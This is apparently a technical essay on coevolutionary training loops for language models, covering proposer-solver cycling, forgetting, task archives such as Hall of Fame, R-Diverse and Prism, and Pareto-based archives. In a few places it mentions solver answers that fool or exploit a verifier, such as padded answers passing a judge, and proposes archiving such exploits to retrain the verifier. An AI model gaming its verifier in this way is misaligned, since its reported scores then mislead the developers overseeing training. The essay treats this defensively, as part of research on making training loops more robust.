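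Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, study a setup closer to a proposer and a solver. Their language model writes programs that generate problems, such as planning a short tour of many cities, and programs that solve them. On the tour problem, keeping only the latest program on each side worked better than training on a fixed distribution of problems, but it worked worse than keeping all earlier programs, especially on larger problems. Either cycling or overspecialisation in the latest opponent would explain the worse results.

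The language model's weights stayed fixed in both experiments. The results show that strategies written by a model can cycle, but they don't show whether training the weights also causes cycling.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Since a run can contain both progress and cycles, it helps to measure how much of each a set of results contains. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any game between two players of the same kind, in which one gains what the other loses, is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part. Let φ(v, w) be v's advantage over w, for example its chance of winning minus ½. In the transitive part, every player has a rating f, and

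φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In the cyclic part, each player's advantages average to zero over all opponents, so its losses to some offset its wins against others. Beating the latest opponent therefore shows real improvement in a purely transitive game, but not in a purely cyclic one.

A table of results can be split into transitive and cyclic parts using only averages. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) interprets the transitive part as each player's average performance, and the cyclic part is whatever those ratings don't explain. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 60% of the time. If a player's advantage over an opponent is its win rate minus 0.5, and its advantage over itself is 0, the average advantages are 0.1 for a, −0.1 for b and 0 for c.

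| Encounter | Advantage | Difference in rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| b against c | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| c against a | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

In the ratings, a comes first, even though it usually loses to c. The cyclic part accounts for 0.12 of the total sum of squares of 0.18, or two thirds. *The Network HHD* (2020) shows that ratings of this kind give the nearest transitive approximation to the results, so no ranking could explain any of the remainder.

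A game with a large cyclic part may have no best player, in which case a mixture of players can be a better goal. *COvolve* (Sygkounas et al., 2026) uses a language model to write both environments and the policies that act in them. It then calculates how often to use each policy so that the agent can still handle earlier environments.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to tasks and solvers, because they are different kinds of player. One can still give each solver an ability and each task a difficulty, then examine the remainder that these don't explain. In the example with text and graphs, the solver averages 60% in every round, so its ability never changes and all the change in its performance is in the remainder. But a large remainder shows only that solvers have different strengths, and evidence of a cycle must also show old strengths returning over time. A small remainder doesn't rule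 out a cycle either, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues warn, a player that seems inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested.

### Getting worse at tasks that never left

A solver can also lose an ability that training still tests. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. In a single long run, the share of attempts that passed rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. The set of problems didn't change, so lack of practice can't explain the drop. Lin calls this over-optimisation, in which continued training narrows the model's output to patterns that earned rewards and overwrites the broader abilities behind them.

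The same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. Penalties for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent it. After ten consecutive 20-step runs, GRPO ended at 20.7% and REINFORCE at 11.8%. Within each run, both lost about 17 points between the best step and the last. Stopping REINFORCE early and continuing from the best checkpoint brought it to 22.2%.

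Those 17 points are probably an overestimate. Lin's pass rates fluctuate a lot, and the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even if ability is constant. Lin also restarted training from different points of the long run. The run restarted from step 50 ended at 81%, and the one from step 150 ended at 0%, which Lin treats as a stark contrast. However, the two runs averaged 27% and 24%, so the final steps exaggerate the difference.

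Forgetting and over-optimisation need different remedies. Adding old tasks back to the training mix can restore a forgotten skill, but it can't help with tasks that were in the mix all along. For those, the developer has to stop training earlier or change the update. It is therefore useful to check first whether the declining tasks are still in training.

Total scores can hide either failure. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that models' benchmark scores rose while the variety of their outputs and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell. *SEAGym* (2026) runs every saved version of an agent on the same 80 training tasks, which reveals tasks the agent used to solve but no longer can, even if its total score has risen. One drop there occurred apparently because an update to the software around the model had broken the way it carried out tasks, while the model's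 knowledge was intact.

### Arms race or cycle?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpreted the rising and falling solve rates in their population as an arms race between teachers and students. The alternation is weak evidence of one. A teacher's reward depended on its student's failures, so it generally fell when the student did better. The solve rate also rises and falls in the text-and-graphs example, where the solver makes no lasting progress. It would do the same in a loop like Fan and colleagues' R-Zero run, where difficulty swings back and forth.

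A developer can tell these apart by saving the solver and a batch of tasks from every round, then testing every solver on every batch.

| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Later solvers do better on every batch, and later batches are harder for every solver | Arms race |
| Batches become easier and harder for all solvers alike | Unstable difficulty |
| Later solvers fail batches that earlier solvers passed | Forgetting or over-optimisation |
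| Lost strengths return while others disappear, repeatedly | Cycle |

Nolfi and Floreano drew such a grid for their predator and prey robots. In an ideal arms race, each generation of predators would catch all earlier prey, and each generation of prey would escape all earlier predators, so predators would win on one side of the grid's diagonal and prey on the other. In their first experiment, the two sides looked much the same.

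If the verifier changes during training, one fixed verifier should score the whole grid. Otherwise, a solve rate can change even when the solver and the task stay the same. Testing each saved verifier on the exploits from earlier rounds would also show whether it can still detect them.

A pure cycle seems unlikely in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' population, since its programs kept getting more complex and the students' LiveCodeBench scores nearly doubled. Some skills could still have cycled during that improvement, as they did among the Core War programs.

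## Archives of past tasks and opponents

A developer who saves old solvers and tasks to diagnose a run can also use them during training. Coevolution researchers have long kept such archives, mainly so that populations don't lose the ability to beat opponents that have died out. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced the standard method, the Hall of Fame, along with two others. Rosin and Belew tested all three on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. According to lecture slides by Hester, they stopped when a player reached perfect play.

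### Picking better tests

Rosin and Belew call the candidates under test hosts and the opponents that test them parasites. Competitive fitness sharing pays a host more for beating a parasite that few other hosts can beat. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, give the formula

fitness of host i = sum of 1/Nⱼ over every parasite j that i beats,

where Nⱼ is the number of times parasite j lost. Suppose four hosts each meet four parasites once:

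| Host | Parasites beaten | Wins | Shared fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.17 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.17 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

Ranking hosts by number of wins puts D last, and selection might then remove the only host that can beat parasite 4. Fitness sharing ranks D above C, so D's ability has a chance to spread. GRPO has a somewhat similar effect, since a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each of 12 successes gets only about +0.6. But GRPO is comparing attempts by one solver at one task, so it can't preserve a specialist that is worse at everything else.

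Shared sampling saves computation by using only a few opponents. Suppose the hosts in the table must test a new generation of parasites, and there is time to use only two hosts. The method first picks a host with the most wins, say A, and then picks D, which beats the parasites A lost to. Together, A and D beat all four old parasites. A and B have the most wins, but neither beats parasite 4.

The Hall of Fame stores the best individual of every generation and tests new candidates against some of these past champions as well as against current opponents. Casas compares it to elitism, which carries the best individuals over to the next generation, except that the stored champions are used to improve the tests, not the population. Lubberts and Miikkulainen report that Rosin also tried shared sampling within the Hall of Fame and found random selection worked just as well.

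They combined all three methods to evolve neural networks that play Go on a small board, then switched off one method at a time. They measured how many generations it took, on average, to beat the program GNU Go:

| Switched off | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| Hall of Fame | 12 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Fitness sharing | 29 |

The Hall of Fame made the least difference in this experiment, but the experiment was a poor test of it because, after seven generations, it held at most seven champions and the networks had had little time to forget anything. GNU Go was also a weak opponent, apparently because its programmers hadn't designed it for such small boards.

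### When old champions crowd out new ones

A Hall of Fame keeps every past champion. If a candidate's opponents are drawn from it at random, the latest champion makes up 10% of the possible opponents after 10 generations and 0.1% after 1,000. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, describe this as ossification. Selection depends more and more on the history of one run and less on current opponents. They cite Nolfi and Floreano's robots evolved with a Hall of Fame, which often lost to robots evolved without one, even though they were better at beating their own ancestors.

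Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods on a similar problem, with simulated predator and prey robots. They ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run, including any steps used for extra testing.

- Archive is the Hall of Fame. The best robot of each generation goes into the archive, and ten random members serve as the next opponents.
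- Maxsolve* works the same way but caps the archive at 25,000 robots and discards those that others consistently outperform.
- Archive* evolves ten populations separately and puts their champions into one shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
- Generalist is Simione and Nolfi's filter, which discards robots that improve only against their training opponents.

At the end, the best predator and prey robots from every run competed against the best opponents from all 40 runs. A predator scores higher the sooner it catches the prey, and the prey scores higher the longer it avoids capture.

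| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist, the only method without an archive, beat the other three by statistically significant margins for both predators and prey. Archive* also clearly beat Archive, so an archive of varied champions works better than a long line of similar ones. Capping the archive made no significant difference. Nolfi and Pagliuca conclude that Archive* also outperforms Maxsolve*, but in the direct comparison neither difference meets their own threshold for significance.

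All four methods made progress in the long run, but only Generalist did so in every phase. The final Hall of Fame robots did better against older opponents, though this trend held only for opponents from up to about four tenths of the run earlier. The size of the archive may be part of the reason. Each generation tested 40 variants of a robot in ten encounters of up to 1,000 steps, so a run probably lasted around 100,000 generations or more. With that many champions in the archive, ten random draws have only about a 10% chance of including any of the latest 1,000.

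Generalist has some memory, because each of its 80 robots stays until another outperforms it. Miconi and Channon make the same point about their own algorithm, which removes an individual after N defeats, so that the population acts as a self-updating archive. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and Nolfi had helped develop the winning method. Still, it suggests that testing a candidate against opponents it didn't train on can help more than training it on a larger archive.

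### Choosing opponents by past results

Another answer to ossification is to keep every old opponent but choose some more often than others. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, did this on a large scale. DeepMind kept frozen copies of its agents in a "league", and a learning agent met each copy with a probability that depended on x, its win rate against that copy. One rule made the probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that still beat the agent. Another used x(1 − x), which favours close contests and has the same shape as the difficulty reward 4s(1 − s).

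Suppose an agent beats three old opponents 95%, 70% and 30% of the time, and each opponent is weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against it. With p = 2, the weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.49, so the agent plays fewer than 1% of these games against the first opponent, about 15% against the second and about 84% against the third. Keeping a mastered opponent in the archive therefore takes up very few games. If the agent starts losing to it again, that opponent's weight rises automatically, but only once the estimate of x reflects the losses. Such rare games provide little new information about x, so some games have to go to opponents the agent appears to have mastered.

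The league also included "exploiters", agents whose purpose was to find weaknesses in the others. Frozen copies of the exploiters joined the league too, so the other agents were still tested for the weaknesses the exploiters had found. Kumar and colleagues count this work among the earlier evidence that playing against past opponents reduces cycling.

A language-model training loop could sample stored tasks using the same formulas, with the solver's current solve rate in place of x. The formula x(1 − x) would exclude tasks that the solver always passes or always fails, which suits GRPO.

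### Replay, scoring and avoiding repetition

Developers use archives in language-model training for three quite different purposes:

- Replaying old tasks puts them back into the solver's training, so that skills don't decay.
- Scoring against old opponents makes a candidate's reward or survival depend on its results against them.
- Penalising repetition lowers the proposer's reward for tasks that resemble stored ones.

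An archive is a Hall of Fame in Rosin and Belew's sense only if new versions are scored against the old opponents in it. Replaying old tasks is different, even though an old task is in a way an old opponent of the solver. Suppose the solver's success on an old task has fallen from 90% to 40%. If that task comes up again, GRPO should help the solver recover, but it doesn't compare the solver with its earlier version, and nothing rejects the update that caused the decline. With a Hall of Fame, the decline would have counted against the new version.

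A repetition penalty is nearly the opposite of a Hall of Fame, because it makes the proposer avoid stored tasks instead of facing them again. A loop can still sensibly combine the penalty with replay, steering the proposer towards new tasks while the solver keeps practising old ones.

Kumar and colleagues used a true Hall of Fame in Core War, but they did not update their language model's weights. The best evidence from a training loop that does update them is about replay and repetition.

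### Questions that only look new

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares tasks only within the current batch, not with those from earlier rounds, and measures similarity by word overlap. Li and colleagues reran R-Zero for five rounds to see the effect of continued training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, barely above the 42.6 it scored before this training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

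When GPT-4o compared each new R-Zero question with the three closest earlier ones, the share it considered duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, R-Zero's own repetition penalty kept falling, which made the questions appear more varied. Li and colleagues call this a diversity illusion. Part of the problem is that the proposer returns to questions that worked in earlier rounds, which a longer memory can fix. The other part requires a better measure of similarity, because questions in different words can require the same reasoning.

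The 71% and 84% are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to answer "duplicate" when in doubt and to treat two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core method, so the rise is more informative than the absolute figures. Repetition can't fully explain the decline, because the share of duplicates was already high early on, when the solver was still improving, and R-Zero's majority answers were also becoming less reliable.

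#### The memory penalty

Li and colleagues' system, R-Diverse, stores each question that passes the difficulty filter. The proposer then earns min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty for repetition within the batch, minus a penalty for resembling the memory:

penalty = ½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

The highest similarity is to the closest stored question, and the average is over the whole memory. For instance, a near copy with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, half of the largest possible difficulty reward. A question with a lower highest similarity of 0.6 but a higher average of 0.45 loses 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Without the average term, the proposer could keep writing slightly different questions about the same few topics.

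Replay uses the same memory. Stored questions make up 30% of the solver's training set in each round after the first.

#### Comparing solutions instead of wording

To measure similarity, R-Diverse uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to turn each question into a short Python function that would solve it. The function must have no comments, take the question's numbers as arguments, and use neutral variable names such as x and y. Another model converts each function into a vector, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

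A question that asks how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm with 35 heads and 94 legs has almost no words in common with one that asks how many cars and motorcycles there are, given the number of vehicles and wheels. Both turn into a pair of linear equations with different numbers, so their code is nearly identical. The code doesn't have to run correctly, since the method only uses it to show how to approach the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in fields that are hard to express as code.

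#### Results and ablations

With R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose in every round, from 49.0 to 50.1, 50.7, 51.6 and 52.6. The larger model's average rose from 49.2 to 56.5. After three rounds, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger, so its main benefit is that training can continue for longer. The smaller model's scores on one competition, the 2025 AIME, rose and fell, at 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 in successive rounds.

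Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using the smaller model:

| Version | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 | |
| No memory penalty and no replay | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| No memory penalty, replay kept | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| Penalty without the highest similarity | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| Penalty without the average similarity | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| No replay, penalty kept | 51.18 | −1.41 |
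| No skill-based similarity | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| Skill-based similarity without the step to code | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Skill-based similarity without the vectors | 51.05 | −1.54 |

Replay added 1.41 points when the memory penalty was on, but only 0.26 when it was off. This is probably because a proposer without the penalty keeps repeating itself, which already gives the solver plenty of practice on old material. The penalty forces the proposer to move on, so old skills go untested unless replay brings them back. A developer who adds a repetition penalty should therefore probably add replay at the same time.

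Every reduced version also scored above R-Zero's peak. If those scores come from the fifth round, as the full system's does, neither the memory nor the skill-based measure is essential for avoiding R-Zero's collapse, though each adds a few points. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

### Counting topics instead of storing tasks

An archive doesn't have to contain any tasks. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, keeps only 128 numbers. The method, Prism, first sorts about 12,500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, into 128 clusters of similar problems. During training it assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and updates that cluster's count n after every batch:

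new n = 0.99 × old n + 0.01 × questions from this batch in the cluster.

A question's reward is

g · (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄)),

where n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The factor g depends on difficulty. It is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and zero below 50% or above 90%. At the ideal difficulty, a question from a cluster that the proposer has hardly visited earns close to 6, one from a cluster with an average count earns 2.8, and one from a cluster with three times the average earns 1.2. Because the terms multiply, a question on a rare topic still earns nothing if it is far too easy or too hard.

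Fading counts are meant to let neglected topics become attractive again. The proposer made only 24 updates in these experiments, so the counts faded little (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79).

Mishra's measurements confirm that R-Zero narrows its range of topics:

| Proposer | Clusters used, of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

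One R-Zero cluster contained 951 questions, nearly all about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Prism's better coverage is less surprising because the reward and the measurement use the same clusters.

The effect on the solver is harder to judge. Prism's scores on the seven benchmarks average 52.5 after four rounds, against 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match Li and colleagues' figures to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely in a new run. In the ablation on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the topic reward alone raised the score from R-Zero's 79.6 to 80.5. Prism also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in each round. That change alone lowered the score to 79.1, while the two changes together raised it to 81.0. These differences amount to a handful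 of problems. Mishra also varied the weight of the topic bonus, which is 5 in the formula above. A weight of 1 gave 78.3 and a weight of 8 gave 78.8, both lower than R-Zero's score.

The main arguments for Prism are that it has the intended effect on the *questions* and adds little time, 2.4 minutes to a round of 145 minutes. However, its map of topics is fixed, so a kind of problem that MATH doesn't contain has to go into the nearest cluster.

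### What to keep

A loop could store at least four kinds of thing, and they are useful for different purposes.

| Stored | Useful for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and their answers | Replay, repetition penalties, testing the solver | The solver may memorise them |
| Solver checkpoints | Detecting lost skills | Expensive to run |
| Proposers | Writing new tasks of an old kind | New tasks need a gate and a verifier |
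| Answers that fooled the verifier | Testing and retraining the verifier | Someone outside the loop has to label them |

Past tasks are easy to archive because text takes up almost no space, but a solver trained repeatedly on the same question may memorize the answer and lose the method for solving it. Archiving an old proposer avoids this problem because it generates questions the solver has never seen.

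Storing past solvers seems closest to a Hall of Fame, but using them to reward the proposer can reward tasks that are now too easy. Suppose the reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's pass rate, and the current solver always passes a task that an old checkpoint passes 30% of the time. The proposer earns 0 for that task against the current solver but 0.7 against the old one. Past champions in a game between equals don't cause this problem, because any candidate ought to be able to beat them.

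Old checkpoints are better for finding tasks that they pass and the current solver fails. These tasks are good candidates for replay because they suggest that the solver has lost a skill and, if the verifier is sound, they are known to be solvable.

An archive of exploits would protect the verifier in the same way. In the padding example, testing every update to the judge on old padded answers would have made its forgetting obvious. This argument rests on an analogy with the Hall of Fame and AlphaStar's exploiters, not on an experiment with a trained judge. The archive also requires outside labels, because exploits are by definition answers that the verifier once accepted.

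### The price of keeping things

Disk space is rarely a problem. A 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so checkpoints from five rounds take only about 40 gigabytes, though saving one at each of 700 steps would take 5.6 terabytes. R-Diverse even took less time per round than R-Zero, about 6 hours instead of 7.5, partly because comparing vectors is faster than comparing the wording of every pair of questions.

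Most of the compute for an archive goes to testing the model on it. Suppose a loop stores 8,000 questions per round. After five rounds, testing the model ten times on every stored question takes 400,000 answers, five times as many as R-Zero needs to filter a round's new questions. Testing it on a random sample of 500 questions takes only 5,000 answers and estimates the average solve rate to within about 2 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to detect a general decline, but it could easily miss the loss of a rare skill.

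Replay gradually becomes wasteful if the old tasks are never retested. If they make up 30% of the training set and the solver now passes 90% of them every time, the solver learns nothing from 27% of the set. In Pu and colleagues' strictly gated run, practice on stored tasks helped for a while and then stopped. A mastered task can still be worth keeping as an occasional test after it is removed from training.

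### Flawed tasks that never leave

An archive can preserve wrong answers along with right ones. R-Diverse stores each question with the solver's majority answer at the time, and requires only that a suitable share of the solver's answers agreed. If the majority was wrong and the solver has since improved, 70% of its attempts might now give the right answer and 30% the old one. If replay uses the stored answer, GRPO then gives each wrong attempt an advantage of about +1.5 and each right attempt about −0.7, which pushes the solver back towards a mistake it had largely stopped making. Taking a new vote before each replay would fix this case, but it would also replace some correct stored answers with wrong ones that most of the solver's attempts now agree on. With a grounded verifier, the loop can run the code again instead of voting.

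The danger is greatest for an archive of the *hardest* tasks, which the Hall of Fame idea suggests if tasks are treated as opponents. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 2% of the proposed tasks, so that no attempt matches it, and 5% of the sound tasks are still too hard for the solver. An archive of unsolved tasks is then 29% flawed. If the solver later learns to do four fifths of the hard but sound tasks, those leave the archive, and the flawed share rises to 67%. Fitness sharing would worsen the problem, because a solver that happened to reproduce a wrong official answer would receive the whole reward for that task.

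Hillis didn't need to check that tasks were solvable, but a language-model loop needs some evidence of this before it stores a task as a strong opponent. One correct solution from any past or present solver is enough if the verifier is sound. This rule excludes hard tasks that no solver has solved yet. Those can go in a separate pool, which the solver tries occasionally without its failures counting against it.

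## Selecting tasks by Pareto dominance

A loop that stores its past tasks soon has too many to test on them all, and many of them measure the same thing. Selecting by solve rate doesn't remove the redundant ones, because ten versions of one exercise can all have a solve rate of one half. In 2001, coevolution researchers began to develop a different criterion, based on whether a task reveals differences between solvers.

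### One objective per task

Ficici and Pollack (2001), in *Pareto Optimality in Coevolutionary Learning*, proposed treating each opponent a candidate meets as a separate objective, instead of adding the results together. Noble and Watson made a similar proposal the same year. This approach, called Pareto coevolution, compares candidates by dominance. One solver dominates another if it passes every task the other passes and at least one more.

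Suppose three solvers attempt four tasks:

| Solver | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each passes a task that the other fails. Their equal averages hide this difference. Averages also depend on how many tasks of each kind the set contains. Adding a copy of task 2 raises A's average to 60% and lowers B's to 40%, but it does not change which solvers dominate which.

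A task distinguishes two solvers when one passes it and the other fails. Task 2 distinguishes A from B and C, and task 3 distinguishes B from A and C. Every solver passes task 1 and fails task 4, so those tasks don't distinguish any solvers. Tasks 2 and 3 are therefore enough to show which solvers dominate which.

If k of n solvers pass a task, it separates k(n − k) pairs of solvers. With s = k/n, that equals n²s(1 − s), so the difficulty reward 4s(1 − s) is proportional to the number of distinctions the task makes. If the three solvers' results stand in for one solver's attempts, task 2 has s = 1/3 and earns 0.89. Because the reward scores each task separately, a copy of task 2 also earns 0.89, even though it adds no new distinction.

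### A small set of tests can be enough

Nobody can test a solver on every possible task, so it matters how much a limited set can reveal. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, De Jong and Pollack described an ideal comparison based directly on solvers' underlying abilities, such as the hidden numbers in the numbers game. They proved that test results can reproduce this comparison exactly. *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004) is the longer version of that work.

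The proof uses a "complete evaluation set", which contains, for every ordered pair of solvers (a, b), a test on which a does better than b, if any such test exists. Suppose a dominates b on a complete set, but b is better at some ability. Then b does better than a on some possible test, so the complete set must contain such a test. This contradicts the assumption that a dominates b. A similar argument works in the other direction.

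A complete set can also be small. One test per ordered pair of solvers is enough, so n solvers need at most n(n − 1) tests. For ten solvers that is 90, no matter how many tasks exist. But the set is complete only for those ten, and an eleventh solver may require new tests.

The theorem also requires that one solver be better than another at some ability exactly when there is a test on which it scores higher. A task with a wrong official answer violates this condition, because a solver that makes the same mistake outscores one that doesn't. One such task shifts an average over 1,000 tasks by only 0.1 percentage points, but it can prevent a better solver from dominating a worse one. A rule that keeps tasks for the distinctions they make may also keep the faulty task, because no sound task favours the mistaken solver in this way. Pareto selection therefore needs a stricter gate and verifier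 than averaging does.

De Jong and Pollack built an algorithm called DELPHI on this idea. A new learner replaces an old one only if it dominates the old one. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes all the distinctions its parent makes and at least one more. They tried DELPHI on a numbers game called compare-on-one, in which each test checks learners only on the dimension where the test's own value is highest. If all the tests have their highest value on the same dimension, the other dimensions go unchecked, so overspecialisation is a constant danger.

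In the hardest version, with five numbers, 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. Over 100 runs, only methods that made tests compete with their parents for distinctions between learners kept improving the learners' lowest number. The other methods regressed because they neglected some of the numbers. In another experiment, de Jong and Pollack rotated the game's coordinates by 30 degrees so the underlying abilities no longer matched the stored numbers, but the tests still lined up roughly with the abilities.

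DELPHI's strictness can also stop its progress, because it accepts only candidates that measure as better than an existing one. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, de Jong rounded every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before comparing. This hid small improvements, and DELPHI made no progress.

### Archives that can't lose ground

De Jong's remedy was an archive, known as IPCA, that also accepts candidates that are merely *different* in a useful way. It stores solvers and tests separately and works as follows:

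1. Remove every stored solver that another stored solver dominates on the stored tests.
2. Generate new solvers and new tests.
3. Add any new test that is needed to show that a new solver is useful. A solver is useful if no stored solver dominates it or has exactly the same results. Also add a test that defeats a new solver if no stored test does.
4. Add the useful new solvers, and repeat. Never remove a test.

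De Jong proved that this archive improves steadily, in the following sense. If a stored solver can pass a set of stored tests, then at every later time some stored solver can pass that whole set. This holds because a solver leaves only when another dominates it, which requires passing every test the first one passes. Each solver that enters also passes a set of tests that no single stored solver could pass before. If an older solver could pass everything the newcomer passes, it would either dominate the newcomer or have identical results, and step 3 would have kept the newcomer out.

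The guarantee requires pass-or-fail results and a test archive that can grow without limit. Eventually reaching the best possible set of solvers also requires a finite number of possible solvers and tests, and a generating process that has some chance of producing each one.

Pareto dominance also compares solvers only on the tests in the archive. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the archive holds only tasks 2 and 3, because task 1 doesn't distinguish between the solvers. A new solver D = (0, 1, 1, 0) then appears to dominate all three, and selection removes them, even though D fails task 1, which they could all pass. A task that every current solver passes can therefore become informative when a later solver fails it.

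#### Limiting the archive

De Jong then tried to limit the number of tests with a layered version, LAPCA. The first layer contains the solvers that no other solver dominates. The second contains the solvers that no other solver dominates once the first layer is removed. In the example, A and B are in the first layer and C is in the second. LAPCA keeps a chosen number of layers and enough tests to separate solvers in the same layer or in neighbouring layers, and drops all other tests.

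De Jong showed that adding layers to LAPCA's archive can delay forgetting but can't guarantee against it. As better solvers arrive, every solver in the archive comes to pass the oldest test. The test then no longer distinguishes between solvers, so LAPCA drops it, and new solvers that fail it can enter the archive. Each new solver that passes all the remaining tests pushes the older solvers down a layer, until the last solver that could pass the dropped test falls out of the archive.

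MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, instead looks for the solver with the highest expected utility, meaning the one that passes the most tests, and guarantees steady progress towards it. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, MaxSolve limits its size by removing dominated and redundant members. On an abstract test problem, it was more efficient than IPCA over a range of settings.

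| Archive | What it looks for | Stored tests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCA | All solvers that no other dominates | Never removed | No loss on any set of stored tests that one solver could pass |
| LAPCA | Several layers of such solvers | Removed if they separate no nearby solvers | None, though it often progresses steadily |
| MaxSolve | The solver that passes the most tests | Limited in number | Steady progress in expected utility |

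IPCA and MaxSolve guarantee different things. Suppose one solver passes 60 tests and another passes 61, but each passes at least ten that the other fails. IPCA keeps both. By MaxSolve's goal, the second is better, even if it has lost an ability that a developer cares about. MaxSolve's goal is closer to how people usually judge language models, by average benchmark scores, which can also hide the loss of an ability.

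### Smaller archives, but not clearly better players

Monroy, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2006), in *Coevolution Of Neural Networks Using A Layered Pareto Archive*, compared LAPCA with a Hall of Fame by evolving neural networks to play the video game Pong. The two archives produced equally good players, but LAPCA needed significantly less space. A smaller archive could matter a good deal for a loop that has to retest its solver on stored tasks.

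Maxsolve*, a variant of MaxSolve, had no significant advantage over a Hall of Fame with the predator and prey robots. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* explains that MaxSolve needed changing because its rule for removing dominated opponents assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which isn't true of predators and prey. The variant instead compares average results against opponents from ten different phases of the run, which brings back some of the averaging that Pareto methods were meant to avoid. It also worked best with a large archive.

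Guarantees say nothing about speed, as Jaśkowski and Krawiec found in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*. They gave IPCA, LAPCA and a new archive of their own, COSA, one million encounters each on compare-on-one, with ten runs per setting. With five numbers, neither IPCA nor LAPCA substantially raised the lowest number of its best solver. LAPCA's layers filled up with solvers that didn't dominate each other, and comparing them all used up the budget. These are the average numbers of generations that each method completed:

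| | Two numbers | Three numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSA | 981 | 928 | 706 |
| IPCA | 408 | 344 | 345 |
| LAPCA, 3 layers | 915 | 381 | 105 |
| LAPCA, 10 layers | 488 | 51 | 41 |

Earlier work found LAPCA better than IPCA on a similar problem. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suspect the difference arose because their version didn't splice candidates together, but they didn't test this.

COSA keeps few tests by grouping those that measure the same skill at different levels. Two tests can go on the same axis if every solver that passes the harder one also passes the easier one. A solver's position on that axis is the hardest test it passes. COSA keeps one test from each axis, plus a few more tests and solvers that preserve the comparisons. Real games sometimes have few axes. De Jong's *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a small version of Nim with 144 strategies. Removing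 duplicates leaves nine distinct opponents, and two dimensions are enough to describe how a player does against all nine.

Adjusting virulence automatically is another way to keep a coevolutionary search going. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge cite earlier experiments in which it produced good sorting networks and maze-solving agents with much less computation than LAPCA. It addresses loss of gradient but doesn't preserve old skills, so the two methods would be useful for different failures.

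### Checkpoints instead of a population

Most language-model loops train only one solver, so there are no others for the tasks to distinguish it from. Checkpoints saved during training can substitute for other solvers, but they make a worse population than the ones in these experiments because each checkpoint continues training from the one before. If training goes well, later checkpoints mostly dominate earlier ones, and the tasks that separate them show only that the solver has improved.

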